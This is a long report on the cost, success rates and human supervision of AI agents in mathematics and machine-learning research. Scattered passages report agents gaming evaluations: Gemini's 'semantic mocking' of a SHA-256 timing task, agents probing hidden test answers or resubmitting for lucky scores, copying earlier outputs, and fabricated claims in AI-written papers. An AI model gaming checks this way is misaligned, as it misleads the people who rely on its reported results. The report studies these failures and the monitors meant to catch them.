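1. On 1 September researchers set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. The agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. The researchers gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
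3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier question, the same breakdown in a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) or any outside force. They proved that it happens.
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result.
5. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used OpenAI's Codex agent to collect each group's most useful findings and passed these on to the other groups.
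6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents finished the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

Work on Navier–Stokes used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for a century. They produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or some 13 million tokens per agent. All the problems together, including Navier–Stokes, took 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion output tokens.

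OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million. The programmer Simon Willison calculates $15 million for the whole campaign. Neither figure includes input tokens, and the internal model's real cost is unknown.

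The campaign tried all six Millennium problems that were then open and solved one. But one in six is a poor estimate of the success rate, because the researchers took agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

### The dispute over earlier work

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already made progress on a related problem. They had spent about a year developing an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with help from Anthropic's models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August. The two mathematicians then proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down when an outside force acts on it, and verified the proof in Lean.

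Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on the related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations, Scientific American reports. It says its researchers had heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realised that it concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company acknowledges that the pair solved their problem first. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that its own proofs are very different. It also says it is unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped to improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

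The dispute affects the campaign's value as evidence about autonomous research, but not the correctness of the proof, which Lean has checked. Even by OpenAI's account, the campaign started when it did partly because of a rumour that someone else had succeeded. Such a rumour raises the estimated chance that an attempt will work, and so the amount worth spending on it, but a team choosing among untouched problems has no such information.

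### The unit-distance and Riemann results

Much less is known about the cost of two other famous results. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Lin and colleagues later used the conjecture to test Stellar Colosseum. It was a much harder kind of problem than the Erdős problems Aletheia solved in December.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break, so confidence in the result rests on proof-checkers and on experts' reading of the theorem's statement. Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked on the proof with Claude, so it is not evidence of what Claude would have done alone. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation the proof took, so its cost cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

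### What a list of successes leaves out

Successes like these are now common. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong forum user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

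This is strong evidence that mathematics is moving much faster than before. But it does not give the chance that an agent will solve the next problem, because the 100 problems are a list of popular questions, and AI companies may have tried many or few of them. Suppose AI systems produced all 32 solutions. The success rate still depends on how many problems the companies tried and how many attempts they made. If they tried 40 of the problems, they solved 80% of those. If they tried all 100, they solved 32%. If they made 50 separate attempts at each of the 100, and exactly one attempt succeeded on each solved problem, about 0.6% of the attempts worked.

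The cost per solved problem is equally uncertain. If every problem cost $1 million, whether or not it was solved, the cost per solved problem was $1.25 million in the first case and about $3.1 million in the second. The difference would be larger if failed problems cost more than solved ones, as they did in ProofCouncil's June run.

A rate calculated from past successes can also go out of date quickly. The problems solved first tend to be those that suit current models, so the remaining problems are harder on average. The same models would probably solve fewer problems in the next six months, though better models could solve more.

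*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that claims about what AI can do in mathematics should state the expense, the level of human supervision, the tasks and fields, the success rate, and the correctness and quality of the results. The June round of First Proof supplies nearly all of this for ten problems. The announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof reports the computation used and a fair amount about the supervision, but little about the success rate. For the Riemann hypothesis, the correctness is clear but the expense is missing. Lin and colleagues' list of theorems from Stellar Colosseum lacks a success rate.

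### Computation, people and better models

The Navier–Stokes campaign used 10,000 agents, which few universities could pay for. More computation helps, but it does not seem to be the only thing that decides which problems get solved. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Olympiad-level problems, Deep Think's scores rose substantially as the researchers increased its computation by several orders of magnitude, then levelled off. On harder, PhD-level exercises, the scores also rose but stayed much lower. The researchers concluded that extra computation alone would not be enough for research problems, so they built Aletheia.

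People also made important decisions in OpenAI's campaign. They chose the problems, assigned both the positive and the negative versions, and noticed that the result on fluids without viscosity made Navier–Stokes more promising. They then reassigned the agents and arranged for groups to share findings. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. In OpenAI's account, the researchers set the direction and the agents worked out the proof. The account does not show whether the agents would have chosen the same direction by themselves, or how much longer they would have needed.

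The easier fluid problem took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If its solution contained an idea that the agents working on Navier–Stokes needed, trying it first may have saved a great deal of computation. Rerunning the Navier–Stokes work without that result would show how much, but this is probably too expensive for anyone to do.

Better models probably matter more than either. Feng and colleagues report that the January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computation of the July 2025 version to reach the same scores on Olympiad-level problems. Nobody has measured whether that gain carries over to research, but if it did, it would do as much as raising a budget from $6.5 million to $650 million. On the integer-sequence conjectures, single runs of three newer models settled 22 to 30%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, and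 *OEIS Open* describes the costs as similar. AlphaProof Nexus had the more elaborate scaffold, so the newer models probably account for most of the difference.

OpenAI's campaign began days after the company started training its new model, and the researchers switched agents to a further-trained version partway through. They cite the model's sudden improvement as one reason they tried the Millennium problems. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the campaign a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, and added that such costs tend to fall as companies make their systems more efficient.

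## Success rates and costs in machine-learning research

A proof that Lean accepts is correct, however many attempts failed before it. A machine-learning experiment instead produces a score, such as the share of test images that a trained model labels correctly. Repeating the experiment with a different random seed would give a slightly different score, because the seed determines the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. A high score may therefore be luck, or it may come from a flaw in the test that rewards something other than the intended improvement.

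Besides model calls, each attempt needs computer time to train and test what the agent designs. The cost of one success is still *c*/*p*, but *c* includes both, and *p* has to be the chance of a real improvement, which is lower than the chance of a high score.

### How the best of many runs misleads

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training method and runs each one once. The real effects of the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 point to every score. Measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12 points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning change appears to gain 2.8 points. Most of that is luck. If *v* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the real effects and *w* is the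 variance of the error:

- expected real gain of the winner = measured gain × *v* / (*v* + *w*)

Here the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, so the real gain is about 0.56 points.

The agent can correct the estimate by retraining the winning version with a new seed and scoring it on held-out data that was not used to choose it. The luck that made it win does not carry over, so the average gain in a repeat is 0.56 points. A single repeat still has an error of 1 point, and the agent must average 25 repeats to reduce the error to 0.2 points. The bias returns if the agent keeps repeating until it gets a good score and reports only that score.

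Repeats are also useful during the search. The table shows four ways to spend 100 runs.

| Changes tried | Runs of each | Measured gain of the winner | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Trying a quarter as many changes and measuring each four times finds a better one on average, and exaggerates its gain much less.

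This kind of noise affects real comparisons. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks with three seeds each, and the gaps between the leading agents are small relative to the error from seeds. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises machine-learning papers over five rounds, with an AI reviewer scoring each version. For five of its 30 test papers, that reviewer rated the highest-scoring versions an average of 1.6 points above the originals. A separate reviewing system rated the same versions an average of 0.9 points above the originals, though the two scales may not be equivalent.

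### One success in fifteen runs

The ResearchGym benchmark is built from recent papers with their new methods removed, and an agent must find a method that beats the older ones. It has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times on each task, with up to 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and $10 of model calls per run. GPT-5 beat the best older method on a task's main measure in 1 of the 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, where completing one means only producing a valid result.

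Under the spending limits, the one success required at most $150 in model calls and 180 GPU-hours. With one success in 15 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

The successful run was on a task to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. On one of the two main scores, the agent got 0.589, above the published solution's 0.463. On the other it got 0.525, below both the published solution (0.602) and the older method (0.573). With the two scores weighted equally, the agent was about 7% ahead of the published solution. It had found a different method from the paper's, kept track of its results and made one targeted change at a time.

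Most runs were much less disciplined. Agents often committed to an idea without first reproducing the older method's score, or changed several things at once and couldn't tell which had helped. They rarely explored other approaches. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method combined the same two techniques under a different name. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, checked a training log at least six times in the eight hours after it stopped updating, and decided each time that the output was probably delayed. Another copied data files from earlier runs instead of doing the computation itself.

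The researchers looked for the main obstacle by changing one condition at a time:

- **More budget:** they extended the best run on each task by 12 hours and $10, and the results did not improve.
- **A hint:** they told the agent the main idea of the published method. Its average score rose from 39% of the published solution's to 53%, but it still didn't match that solution on any task.
- **Parallel experiments:** they gave the agent a tool for running several jobs at once, and it did worse. In one case it cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.

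The hint and the parallel tool had only one run per task, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that GPT-5 had more trouble carrying out an idea than finding one. Theorem proving looks different, since models there often did much better when given the intermediate results.

Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 63% of the sub-tasks and averaged 62% of the published scores, with twice the time and money. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at getting an experiment to run.

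### Seven newer models on 36 tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in June and July 2026. Each task starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Most tasks involve speeding up software or solving optimisation puzzles, and seven involve developing a machine-learning model. An automatic verifier scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model made three runs per task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, for 756 runs in all.

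| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.74 | 0.79 | $89.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | $33.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | $16.50 |

Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $50 in total, and the best of them scores slightly higher on average than a single $90 run of Opus 4.7. These costs exclude discounts for cached input, so real bills would be lower. The best-of-three scores are probably slightly inflated, because the same verifier score is used both to pick the best run and to evaluate it.

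Across the seven models, the gap between the strongest and the weakest was 0.24 for average scores but 0.12 for best scores. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less consistently.

Almost all the versions agents submitted for scoring ran correctly. Models differed more in how they used the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% of its best score with its first scored version and tested only two or three versions per run. Opus 4.7 started at 53% of its best score and tested nearly 12 versions per run. DeepSeek V4 Pro's final programs scored only 80% of its best because it replaced good versions with worse ones. A scaffold can prevent that loss by saving the best version and restoring it at the end.

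High scores rarely came from new ideas. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be new approaches. The others mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

### Reusing experience

To measure what an agent gains from its own record, the researchers stopped runs near their midpoint and continued each with two copies of the agent. One copy kept everything, while the other kept only the current program, with code comments removed, and lost its notes and earlier context. For six of the seven models, the copy with the full record wrote a next version of the program that scored higher, by 0.04 (Opus 4.7) to 0.15 (LongCat-2.0).

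This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that restarted coding agents improved faster in their first hour. However, Li and colleagues tested only the next version, and those coding agents had been working for many hours. A record may help an agent at first but hinder it later, when it keeps the agent committed to an early conclusion.

Lessons from one task can also help on another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then used it on other tasks of the same type. Average scores on 19 tasks rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, hardly changed for Opus 4.7, and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lessons worked better than giving the models access to all the files from the earlier run.

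These gains are probably overestimated, for a reason closely related to the best-of-*k* problem. The researchers chose the 19 tasks because the models' original scores left room to improve, then measured the gains against those same scores. Some of the scores were low through bad luck, so new runs would have scored a little higher even without lessons.

An agent can also pass on a way of cheating from one run to the next. Gemini's lessons included a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task about speeding up a standard calculation called SHA-256, Gemini computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during timing. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster. In Vaid's experiments, cheating also spread between agents through shared files.

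### How much the scaffold matters

Changing the scaffold made little difference in the same evaluation. Li and colleagues ran three of the models in Claude Code, in their developers' own scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. The models' ranking stayed the same, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. Average scores changed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7.

Opus 4.8 also improved a scaffold automatically, testing its changes on three of the tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks but by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, so measuring only those three would have made the improvement look twice as large. Scores on other types of task did not clearly improve.

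Scaffolds matter more when several agents hand work to one another. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents share their plans, code and results through files. The system won a medal in 82% of the competitions in MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data-science contests, but in only 50% without the shared files. In the RMA memory experiment in mathematics, the system also did much worse without well-kept records.

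### A hundred experiments by one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition model. The agent ran about 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4,800, or about $48 per experiment, excluding the agent's own model calls.

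Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, rose by 27 points to 96.6%. The first change, which added a standard component, accounted for 79.5% of the gain. After 13 experiments the agent had made most of the easy improvements, and it accepted only 6 of the next 29 changes, for an average gain of 0.17 points each.

Even some of those six may have been due to luck. The agent kept a change if it beat the best score so far and discarded it otherwise. If scores vary only at random, the *n*th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*n*. After the first score, 29 changes with no real effect would therefore set about three new records on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30).

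The last phase used ImageNet, a much larger set of images. The agent accepted 2 of 18 changes, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance if none of the 18 had any effect. Harmful changes are less likely to set records, so at least one of the two may still have been a real improvement. But together they raised accuracy by only 0.26 points, and the final design had 20% more parameters than the one it replaced. The research brief had suggested testing results with several seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so.

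The keep-or-discard rule also discouraged ambitious changes, which often make results worse before improving them. During the last phase, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation on the current design.

When the search stalled after the first 42 experiments, people gave the agent access to research papers and told it that it could change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent began to find improvements again. Because the access and the permission came at the same time, their separate effects are unknown. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. One was a reminder to re-tune the training settings at a larger scale, which turned out to be necessary. Two training techniques that had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10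 raised it when a larger model was trained on a dataset with more categories.

### Writing whole papers

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, tries to automate everything from the idea to the finished paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how the more independent of its two versions works:

1. It proposes ideas and drops those too similar to published work.
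2. It writes experiments and searches through variations of them, repairing code that fails and developing the most promising results.
3. It tests how much each part of the method contributes.
4. It writes the paper and looks up references.
5. An automated reviewer scores the result.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

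The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, without editing them, so the number of papers the system would need to write for each acceptance is unknown. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

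A complete run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. The version that starts from human-written code costs $10 to $15 per paper. *AppliedScientist*, which revises an existing paper instead of writing a new one, costs about $65 and uses about nine GPU-hours per paper.

At these prices, judging the papers is the harder problem. On 2025 conference submissions, the AI Scientist's automated reviewer accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If 32% of submissions deserve acceptance, only 43% of the papers this reviewer accepts deserve it. Conference decisions are also inconsistent. When two human committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

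A paper can pass review even if its experiments don't support its claims. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 10 of 37 papers from autonomous systems passed automated review, but human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims among the accepted papers.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has used agents for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings. The agents had to find the best way to train a larger model on labels from a small model that made many mistakes. A score of 0 means the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

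Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000 in model calls and training. At $150 an hour, which Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, the two researchers' time would have cost $16,800 for seven eight-hour days. However, the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

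The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data became part of the search. Some agents tried many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

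Telling each agent to start in a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without this instruction, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, much like the ResearchGym agents.

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models without making the models less capable. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The study made cheating harder by having another model read the agents' code before each run and by hiding one of the benchmarks from the agents.

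On the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Because the researchers used the hidden scores to choose which methods to test further, they ran a separate set of simulated conversations as a final check, which also showed improvements.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried an average of 166 methods per behaviour. The result is stronger evidence for the value of running many cheap experiments than for either group having better ideas.

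Model calls cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus GPU time, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. One common form of cheating was resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance.

### The time people spend

None of these studies reports how many hours people spent checking each result. Wen and colleagues say only that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. Even a quick check can cost more than the research. If an expert at $150 an hour spends four hours on a paper that *AppliedScientist* revised for $65, checking makes up 90% of the $665 total. If only one paper in ten is worth keeping, each paper worth keeping costs $6,650.

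*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent reproduced a published reinforcement-learning result over ten days, with a person checking in once a day. Reproducing a known result is easier to check than finding a new one. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still decide what needs doing.

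### Whether cost rises faster than task length

For any one model, cost per success should rise faster than the length of the task. Suppose each hour of human work costs an agent *r* to attempt, and its chance of success follows the half-life model with a 50% horizon of *H* hours. For a task of *t* hours, dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success gives:

- expected cost of one success = *rt* × 2^(*t*/*H*)

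At the agent's 50% horizon, each hour of successfully completed work costs 2*r*. It costs 4*r* on a task twice as long and 8*r* on a task three times as long. Longer tasks also produce a longer record, so later calls reread more text. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price with caching, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per call costs about $12 for 100 calls but about $28 for 200. Summarising the record reduces this extra cost.

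A better model has a longer *H*, so the cost at its own horizon rises only if *r* does. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined this by dividing the cost of a task by the hours it takes a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3's cost reached $350 an hour at its longest horizon, more than a human engineer's pay. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

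A reply based on METR's data found instead that the cost of a task at the 50% horizon, relative to what a human would charge, did not rise from one leading model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones were not more expensive relative to the human cost either. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost.

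The two analyses disagree partly because they measure cost at different points. Ord's highest figures come from the point where a model has nearly reached its limit and a lot of extra spending lets it complete only slightly longer tasks. A user can avoid most of that expense by stopping earlier or waiting for a better model. The reply is therefore the better guide to whether progress has depended on rising costs, while Ord's figures show how expensive it is to run one model near its limit.

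*The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* notes that comparing costs with hourly wages assumes a task twice as long is worth twice as much. A finished research project may be worth far more than its separate hours, in which case a higher hourly cost could still be worth paying.

In machine-learning research, the cost of computer time may also grow faster than the cost of tokens. In the architecture study, a typical experiment took about two and a half hours, but the longest, a full training run on ImageNet, took about six days, and cheaper model calls would not have shortened it.
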